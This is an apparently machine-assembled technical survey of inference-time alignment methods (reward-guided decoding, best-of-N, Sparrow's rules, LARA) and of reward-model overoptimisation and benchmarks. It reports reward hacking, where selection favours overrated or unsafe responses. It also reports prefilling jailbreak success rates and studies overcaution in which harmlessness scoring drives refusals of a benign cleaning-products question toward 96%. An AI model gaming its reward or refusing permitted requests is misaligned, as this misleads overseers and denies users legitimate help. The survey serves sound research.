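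This form can represent any preferences that an ordinary reward model can, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged and can make the values of $e^r$ sum to one, as probabilities must. However, the proof applies to complete responses. When generating one token at a time, multiplying next-token probabilities only approximates sampling from the tilted distribution, because exact sampling would have to account for every possible continuation.

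The approximation works well in practice. In comparisons with ARGS, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses 65% of the time and those of ARGS 26% of the time. Against a policy trained with DPO on the same data, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. It took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also steer a 70-billion-parameter policy, closing more than 70% of the gap between that policy and a version trained with DPO. Both models came from the Tulu 2 family, and the method requires them to share a tokenizer.

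Another approach is to learn a value function, which uses an unfinished response to predict the score that the finished one will get. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared one such method, CD-Q, with ARGS and with a reward model trained on unfinished responses, and found that CD-Q did best. The reward model's training was based on the assumption that every opening of a preferred response is itself preferable, which isn't always true because a bad answer can start well.

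*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) scores blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. The policy writes several versions of a block, the reward model picks one, and the policy continues from there. The method samples more versions of early blocks than of later ones. With a budget of 12 samples for four blocks, for example, it might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each block. The reasoning is that the opening often determines the rest of the answer, since an answer that begins by agreeing to help with a crime is hard to correct later.

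The team compared this schedule with best-of-30 using the same amount of computation, across eight language models and four tasks. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method beat the policy's ordinary output. The front-loaded search did better in 31 of the 32 comparisons. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 83.0% to 90.7% on harmful questions and from 53.7% to 77.2% on school mathematics. Sampling equally across all blocks did less well, and sampling more in the later blocks did worst. Quamar and colleagues expected early blocks to matter less in tasks such as writing code, where the final statement can decide whether the program works.

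All of these methods choose among tokens or passages that the policy has already proposed. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use the reward model to propose tokens as well. Their method measures the policy's uncertainty about its next token. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the method calculates the gradient of the reward, which estimates how much the score would rise for each possible token at that position. It inserts the most promising token and lets the policy continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times for each passage and keeps the version with the highest reward.

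The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model. The harmful requests came with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer.

| Method | Successful attacks | Safe requests refused | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 54.0% | 6.0% | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 92.0% | 51.4% |
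| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| Gradient guidance | 26.2% | 3.6% | 94.3% | 54.0% |

Gradient guidance has its clearest advantage against the attack, which supplies an opening that makes safe continuations rare. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and sampled passages from the policy alone, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%. Gradient guidance took less than a third as long as best-of-64 on MMLU-Pro, which, like ARC-Challenge, tests knowledge and reasoning and has long answers. On short conversations, it took about a quarter longer. It also refused more safe requests than best-of-64, including one for Minnie Mouse's home address.

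### Adding a principle without retraining

A general reward model can make a bad choice more likely, as it did with the toxic-gas instructions. A developer can correct this at inference time by adding a harmlessness score to the general score. In the previous section, the harmlessness scores were −1.0 for the instructions, 0.8 for the useful warning and 1.5 for the refusal. With a weight of 2 on these scores, soft best-of-N at a temperature of 1 picks the warning 69% of the time, the refusal 23% and the instructions 8%. Another product built on the same policy can use a different weight or none.

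DeepMind did something like this with Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model that answered questions and could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022) wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". They trained one reward model on people's overall preferences and another, the rule model, to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. The rule was part of the rule model's input, as in RewardAnything three years later.

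For each reply, Sparrow wrote eight candidates, four of them based on search results. It showed the user the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar r_{\text{pref}})\;\times\;\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

The first factor is the preference score mapped to a number between 0 and 1, with an average response at 0.5. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ that the response followed each rule.

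Because the second factor is a mean, a response that almost certainly breaks one rule can still outscore one that probably follows each of them. Suppose the rule model gives one response a 1% chance of having followed one of the 23 rules and a 95% chance for each of the others. Its second factor is 0.78, compared with 0.95 for a response with a 95% chance for every rule. If the first response's preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.57. The second response, with an average preference score, gets only 0.48. Using the lowest $p_i$ instead of the mean would prevent this.

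Glaese and colleagues also trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning on both scores. When people tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Choosing among candidate responses increased how often people preferred the system's answers, whether or not the policy had been trained with reinforcement learning. Using both methods gave the best results for preference and rule-following. The system did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data for these rules, and web searches often found convincing support for responses that broke them.

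GenARM's token-level reward models allow a similar adjustment within a response. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and another on comparisons of harmlessness. They then multiplied the policy's next-token probabilities by the outputs of both models, each raised to a power that served as its weight. Changing the weights moved the responses from very helpful to very harmless without retraining. In evaluations using GPT-4, the results were about as good as those of policies trained separately for each balance. The two 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer a 65-billion-parameter policy.

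It's even possible to apply a principle without a reward model. In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) run the policy twice at each step, once with the written principle in the prompt and once without. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The method adds this reward to the prediction made with the principle, so it exaggerates whatever the principle changed:

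$$p(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $c$ is the principle. The published reward also includes the ratio for the previous token, but that ratio is the same for every candidate token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Suppose the principle raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other tokens stay in the same proportions to one another. With $\beta = 1$, the method raises that probability further, to 0.62.

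Zhu and colleagues report that this method matched or beat the methods they compared it with in tests of two 7-billion-parameter models on general dialogue, summarisation and requests for a particular style. It needs no training data, and a developer can switch principles by editing a sentence. But the ratio only measures how much the principle changes the policy's prediction. If the policy interprets the principle wrongly, the method amplifies the error, and there is no separately trained model to detect it. Zhu and colleagues also say the policy must already have the knowledge it needs to answer.

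### Setting the weight

Best-of-N with two scores still needs a weight. Chittepu and colleagues calculate it from a limit on harm, as Safe RLHF does during training, but leave the policy unchanged. Their method, called LARA, scores each response as

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

where $r$ is helpfulness and $c$ is a cost that rises with harm. To find $\lambda$, the team had the policy write 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and scored every response for helpfulness and cost. For any trial value of $\lambda$, they could then estimate the average cost under the tilted distribution by giving each response a weight of $e^{r_\lambda/\beta}$. The average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit. To be cautious, the team repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and took a value near the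 top of the range. This took about two minutes.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20. Lower costs are safer.

| Limit on average cost | Weight $\lambda$ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

Each further gain in safety is harder to achieve than the last. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises the weight on safety tenfold, so helpfulness has almost no influence on which response is chosen. No weight can meet a limit of −5.00 because the policy generates too few responses that are that safe.

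The limits are hard to interpret because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the position of zero arbitrary. They also set different limits to suit different policies, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen. Such numbers aren't much use in a public debate about acceptable harm. Like Safe RLHF, the method also lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. The weight suits the prompts and sample size used to find it, so the average cost may exceed the limit if users ask riskier questions than those 2,000 prompts.

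In tests on 1,024 prompts, best-of-20 with the calculated weight achieved the best compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods, as scored by separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF, which trains the policy, did better still. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing the weight made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two qualities well, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. They may be right, but it is also possible that the choice of weight mostly affected features that influence the scores of reward and cost models but not those of other judges.

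A developer who has examples with known right answers can fit the weights to them directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine any number of language models and reward models in what they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool:

$$\pi_\omega(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Each $s_i$ is either a reward score or the log-probability that a language model gives the response, and each $\omega_i$ is a weight, which can be negative. The method samples responses from one of the language models and chooses among them with soft best-of-N. It fits the weights on 200 examples so that the chosen responses are right as often as possible.

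Negative weights were useful for bad reward models. In one experiment, the team paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and tested the pair on multiple-choice science questions. The vision-language model alone was right 63.4% of the time. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its fitted weight became negative. A reward model that usually scores wrong answers higher is still informative, because the answers it scores lower are more likely to be right. Accuracy therefore improved even with a very poor reward model, whereas following its scores alone would have greatly reduced it.

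A second experiment pooled four small language models on school mathematics problems, with up to 200 samples for each problem. The fitted pool usually did better than best-of-N using any single model's scores or the plain sum of all four. When Gemma 3 1B wrote the responses, its own scores got a weight of about zero, while those of Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate of the four, got 33.9. The exception was when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the responses. It was already right 81.5% of the time, and every method improved on that only slightly.

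These experiments used an artificial reward model and no learned model of a principle, so they are a proof of concept for combining principles. They also relied on answer keys, which rarely exist for honesty or harmlessness. If a developer fitted the weights to users' approval instead, and users tended to prefer riskier answers, a harmlessness score could get a negative weight, and the system would then favor harmful answers. Developers should probably require the weight of any score that represents a principle to be positive.

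### Choosing outputs compared with training the policy

Training on a score takes a lot of computation once but adds none per answer, while best-of-N adds computation to every answer. Suppose a training run uses as much computation as writing ten million answers. Best-of-16 writes 15 extra responses for each one it shows, so it uses more computation in total after about 670,000 answers. A popular assistant would pass that point quickly, but a specialised tool, or a principle that applies to a small fraction of requests, might never reach it. The break-even point is different for steering with a token-level reward model, which writes only one response and adds one reward-model calculation per token.

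Using a reward score at inference time is much easier to reverse than training on it. If a new honesty score makes answers worse, a developer can remove it and get exactly the old behaviour back. A team that trained on the score can restore an earlier copy of the policy, but it loses all other training done since then, and trying a different weight for the score requires another training run. Inference-time methods are a weak safeguard for models with downloadable weights, however, because anyone who runs the policy can leave out the reward model.

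The most serious limit is that selection can only choose among the responses the policy produces. If one response in a thousand is acceptable, 64 samples will include an acceptable one only 6% of the time, and it takes about 2,300 samples to have a 90% chance. The unreachable limit in LARA's table is one example. Lin and Zhang's results for a smaller policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, may be another, since best-of-64 reduced successful attacks only from 67.8% to 65.9%. The policy may have written few safe responses after the attacker's opening, or the weaker reward model in that test may have failed to pick them. Drawing more samples helps when safe responses are rare, but it can make a weak reward model's selections worse by creating more chances for a mistake.

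Reinforcement learning also starts from the policy's own samples, but its gains accumulate. When a rare good response earns a high reward, training makes similar responses more common, so later samples can include even better ones. Developers can get some of this benefit by training the policy to imitate the responses that best-of-N selects. Meta did this with Llama 2, as Beirami and colleagues note, and researchers have since developed ways to train a policy to reproduce best-of-N's output from a single sample.

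## When does choosing the highest score make outputs worse?

A reward score is an estimate of quality, and the reward model often overestimates the response with the highest score. A little selection usually improves outputs, because most differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Stronger selection finds rare responses that score well by mistake, so quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and it can happen with best-of-N, reinforcement learning and DPO.

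*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders may overestimate or underestimate an item's value, but the highest bid usually comes from someone who guessed too high, so the winner overpays. Best-of-N has the same problem because it picks the response with the highest estimated quality.

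Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that one response in a thousand is worthless and scores higher than all the good ones. On random pairs of responses, this reward model is right about 99.8% of the time. But with best-of-16 sampling, the chosen response is worthless 1.6% of the time, and this rises to 6% with best-of-64 and 63% with best-of-1,000. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but a larger sample is more likely to include a worthless response.

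### How true quality rises and falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges, because paying people to judge enough responses would have been very expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

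For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the original policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The number $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it in a new experiment with up to 60,000.

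The table shows an invented example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$.

| Samples (N) | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, or 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. It falls to zero at $d = a/b$, or 5, which no developer could reach by drawing samples. With these numbers, overoptimisation is hardly a practical concern, because best-of-64 already achieves 92% of the maximum gain. It becomes a practical concern with a worse reward model. If $b$ is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the gain peaks at about 6 samples and falls to zero by about 150.

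Larger proxy reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $d\,(a - b \ln d)$. It needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved, much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

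DPO has no separate reward model, but its outputs can also get worse with too much optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty for moving away from the starting model was loosened, win rates rose and then fell, and the type of curve used to describe this effect in reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a loose penalty, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data.

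Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain these falls in quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality 2 points above average, and error accounts for the other 2. The score exaggerates the improvement, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues use this argument to show that the falls must have another cause, such as large errors concentrated among the highest scores.

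### Is the fall inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues describe the rise and fall in quality as inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods, including best-of-N. As N grows, best-of-N picks almost entirely from the policy's highest-scoring responses. If those responses are worse than the ones scored just below them, the average quality of its picks must eventually fall.

Their theorem is weaker than the word "inevitable" implies. It allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as N increases. Since quality changes direction at most once in each case, the best N would be easy to find. But this limit is guaranteed only if true quality also changes direction at most once as the score increases, a condition the theorem omits. If quality rises, falls and rises again from the lowest scores to the highest, best-of-N results can change direction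 twice.

To keep outputs from getting worse, Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging, which means relying less on the highest scores. One way is soft best-of-N, where a higher temperature makes the choice more random. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best temperature using a set of responses whose true rewards are known. Those rewards could come from a judge that is too expensive to use on every request. Lowering the temperature helps as long as the higher-scoring responses among those chosen still have higher true rewards on average. At the best temperature, the correlation between score and true reward has dropped to zero.

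In one experiment, the team took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores of the top 5% so that higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 samples or more, the tuned soft version of best-of-N achieved roughly 10% more true reward than the ordinary version. The team also trained small reward models on comparisons in which 25% of the labels had been made incorrect. Hedging again avoided the fall in true reward, and when a reward model's scores were consistently misleading, the best setting ignored them.

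Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates on models that control robots and calls the benefit modest. No single temperature gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations for every type of scoring error.

### Is best-of-N a good method?

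If the goal is the highest average true reward, best-of-N is provably not the best method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show this by comparing two costs. With too few samples, the policy may not write a good response. With too many, selection magnifies the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as before, so the average squared error of the chosen responses can be up to N times as large as that of ordinary ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case shortfall in true reward is

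$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses, and $C$ is larger when the policy rarely writes good ones. If $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best choice is about 160 samples, with a shortfall of 0.019. With 10,000 samples the shortfall is 0.1. The best possible method has a worst-case shortfall of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which is only 0.001 here.

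Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, a method that limits the influence of overestimated scores. Under the usual tilted distribution, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score, so one overestimated response can dominate. Under their method, the probability grows only in proportion to how far the score is above a cutoff, and responses below the cutoff are never picked. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favors high scores, so drawing more samples doesn't make it favor them more.

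The cautious method's practical advantage is smaller than the theory suggests. The team tested Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with about 8,000 samples per problem. With OASST, a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences in the paper weren't statistically significant, even though the team tuned the cautious method while keeping the number of samples for best-of-N fixed.

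The conclusion about best-of-N changes when the goal is a high win rate, which is how often the chosen response is better than an ordinary one from the same policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies this goal and measures a reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of responses. The paper proves that, in this setting, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than the best method.

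The two results don't contradict each other, because one is about average reward and the other is about win rate. In the problems where best-of-N has a poor average reward, a few rare responses are extremely valuable, and missing them lowers the average a lot. A win rate counts an extremely valuable response as one win, the same as a response that is only slightly better than the one it is compared with.

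Sriraman and Block consider the win rate more natural when people can only compare responses, because nobody observes a numerical true reward. That seems right for choosing between chat replies, but the win rate is less suitable for safety, because a slightly clumsy reply and instructions for making a poison would each count as one loss. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rare disasters should care about the average reward, with a very low reward for a disaster.

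Even when the goal is the win rate, best-of-N gets worse if N is too large. Sriraman and Block address this by drawing N responses and picking one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, for example, the method picks from the top 20. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one worthless response in a thousand, worthless responses make up about 5% of the top fiftieth. The method would therefore pick a worthless response about 5% of the time however many samples it drew, whereas best-of-N would pick one almost every time once N was large enough.

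They say this variant eliminates reward hacking, meaning that performance doesn't decline as N grows. It can still pick overrated responses, and the developer has to choose M instead of N. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common.

### Choosing the number of samples

A developer can't use the reward score to decide when to stop drawing samples. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) showed this with three policies on GSM8K. When OASST chose the responses, the average score kept rising with N, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single response to best-of-256.

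| Policy | Chosen by OASST | Chosen by Skywork V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

Skywork V2, a newer reward model of similar size, did not make any policy's outputs worse. Qwen with OASST did best with a single sample. Qwen is the strongest of the three policies, so it had the least to gain from a weak reward model's choices.

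The developer therefore needs some evidence of true quality. HedgeTune requires true rewards for all the sampled responses, but Schweisthal and colleagues need only one per prompt, such as a record of whether the response a user saw solved the problem. Best-of-N makes a response whose score is at percentile $u$ about $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling, so they weight each recorded response by that factor. For best-of-8, a response at the 95th percentile counts 5.6 times, and one at the median counts 0.06 times. They also use predicted outcomes to reduce the noise in these estimates.

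Value Maximization and Safe Improvement are two proposed ways to choose N. Value Maximization picks the N with the best estimated result. Safe Improvement calculates a conservative lower bound on how much each N improves on a single response and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it uses a single response.

For Qwen with OASST, always using N = 256 samples lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Value Maximization lost 0.8 points on average and made a harmful choice in 73% of trials, while Safe Improvement lost 0.2 points and made a harmful choice in 14%. Safe Improvement's caution limits gains when the reward model is good. For Gemma with Skywork, it gained 20.6 points, compared with 22.9 for Value Maximization. Large values of N are also hard to evaluate, because nearly all the weight falls on a few high-scoring responses. At N = 256, the 3,973 recorded responses were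 only about as informative as 25 equally weighted ones.

Another option is to draw many samples but lower the scores of unfamiliar ones, since a reward model is more likely to misjudge text unlike what it was trained on. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on the policy's typical responses. A poor prediction probably means the response is unusual, so the method lowers its score in proportion to the error. On GSM8K, accuracy with ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples, while accuracy with the penalty peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

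The same experiments raise doubts about how much the reward model contributed. Choosing the most familiar response without using the reward score gave 80.3% on GSM8K at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, familiarity alone gave 22.1%, familiarity combined with the reward score gave 11.0%, and the reward score alone gave 1.7%. The reward model was again OASST, so the results may mostly show that familiarity picks better responses than a poor reward model does.

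### Are single-principle scores more exposed?

A single-principle reward model should make fewer mistakes about its own criterion, because the question is easier to answer. Someone judging only which of two replies is more honest doesn't have to weigh honesty against tone, detail and safety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) quantifies this advantage. If an overall verdict weights K criteria equally, a difference on one criterion affects it only 1/K as much as it would affect a verdict on that criterion alone. The information in a comparison grows with the square of this effect, so the overall verdict provides about 1/K² as much information about the criterion. With five criteria, one verdict on honesty provides as much information about honesty as roughly 25 overall verdicts.

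Better information should mean fewer large errors, so output quality should peak later. OpenAI's confession experiment fits this argument, since a judge that was bad at checking word counts could still reward honest admissions of getting them wrong. But the advantage depends on the principle being narrow, so a broad one like "do what's best for humanity" would gain little.

A single-principle score can also make outputs worse even when it is accurate. Suppose a policy refuses 5% of the time when users ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a harmlessness model correctly gives refusals the highest score. Best-of-4 then refuses 19% of the time, best-of-16 56%, and best-of-64 96%. A more accurate harmlessness model wouldn't prevent this, because the score doesn't include usefulness. Reinforcement learning can have the same result, as when Anthropic's good-for-humanity policy became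 evasive with more training.

It is hard to protect every quality of a response with a rubric, because listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it studied was for things a response should contain, and only 8.6% was for things it should avoid. As training continued, the policies met more of the criteria, but their responses also got longer and included more incorrect claims. According to the paper, this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

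Training also favours the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that awards the same points for correctly deciding how urgent a case is as for reminding the patient to drink water, although only the first requires clinical reasoning. When the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases, they found that naming a relevant item without analysing it earned substantial reward. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower the score, because no criterion prohibited it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random selection of the criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them, but this isn't possible when there is only one criterion.

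These rubrics contain many criteria and still miss things that matter, so a single principle should miss far more. A general reward model offers some protection because it scores an empty or padded answer on everything that influenced the annotators. But it can still make mistakes, such as giving high scores to text with extra spaces between words, and a broad score gives it more ways to be wrong. Better data can reduce those errors, but no amount of data on harmlessness will make a harmlessness score include usefulness. A single-principle score is therefore probably riskier to maximise by itself, unless the principle covers nearly everything that matters about the output. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing the two kinds of reward model under equally strong selection.

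A developer can avoid empty refusals by using the principle as a filter and choosing the response with the highest general score among those that pass. However, the filter may pass some unsafe responses by mistake, and one of these may get the highest score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that even if such mistakes are very rare, the chosen response can be unsafe almost every time as N grows. This can happen when the unsafe responses that pass the filter are more likely than the safe ones to get extremely high general scores. That could easily be the case with harmful requests, since a detailed answer may look more helpful than a careful one.

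They tested this on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a safety filter and a helpfulness reward model from the Safe RLHF team. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the chosen responses unsafe with one sample and 13.4% with 256. With a Skywork reward model and the same filter, 6.8% were unsafe at 256 samples. All the responses that passed the filter were unsafe in only 1.6% of cases. Most of the unsafe choices therefore happened because the general reward model scored an unsafe response higher than a safe one that had also passed the filter. The system's safety thus depended on both models, even though only the filter was meant to judge safety.

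## How can one check that a reward model measures what it should?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of its training data, and count how often it gives the higher score to the response labeled better. High accuracy shows that the scores agree with the labels on those pairs, but not why they agree. If the honest answers in a test also tend to be more detailed, a model that scores detail will appear to measure honesty. To show that a score measures a single principle, developers therefore also need both parts of the purity test, which check that the score responds to the principle and to nothing else.

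### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

A reward model that guesses will get 50% of pairs right. The highest possible accuracy is often well below 100%, because people disagree about which response is better. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. For 45.6% of pairs, some annotators preferred one response overall and others preferred the other. On harmlessness, annotators agreed completely on 87.1% of pairs, perhaps because many pairs contained no harmful response.

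The leading benchmarks avoid most of this disagreement by using responses verified as right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In the factuality domain, the bad responses contain subtle errors, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only if two language models agreed on it. In the domain for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked each response. The other three of these five domains cover mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

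The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to testing whether a reward model measures only what it should. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers' scores.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style. It has a right and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote both in most cases, so that the wrong response wouldn't be recognisable as a weaker model's work. Each response has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt, on which random guessing would score 50%. In the three hard pairs, the wrong response has the more elaborate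 style.

The table shows recent scores, most of them from a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). The ArmoRM scores come from Wang and colleagues' paper.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 25 | 50 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| INF, 70B | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 |
| Auto-Rubric, a 32B judge with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 |
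| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 |

The Llama-based Skywork model also had the highest score in Malik and colleagues' 2025 table. It scored 98.4 for staying on topic and 96.7 for safety, but only 66.3 for following precise instructions. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the best model in 2024 scored 46.6, which is worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* reports 70.1 for the Qwen-based Skywork V2 model, and the Llama-based one must have scored at least 78 to reach its RM-Bench average of 92.8. Reward models have become much better at choosing the correct answer regardless of style, at least for the errors and styles that RM-Bench includes.

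A claim that a reward model has the best score should be checked against a full list of competing models. *RightDiff* (November 2026) describes its reward model as state of the art, with a score of 76.1 on RM-Bench, but its comparison leaves out the Skywork V2 models.

### Does higher accuracy lead to better outputs?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it will choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, then had each of 113 reward models choose the best. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87.

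Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much weaker guide to how well a reward model worked in PPO training. The team trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO, even if its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download that reward model.

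Smaller experiments have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against each of three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score but produced the weakest policy, although ranking the reward models by their average score over five benchmarks matched the ranking of their policies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but they used only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation for the original RewardBench among top models.

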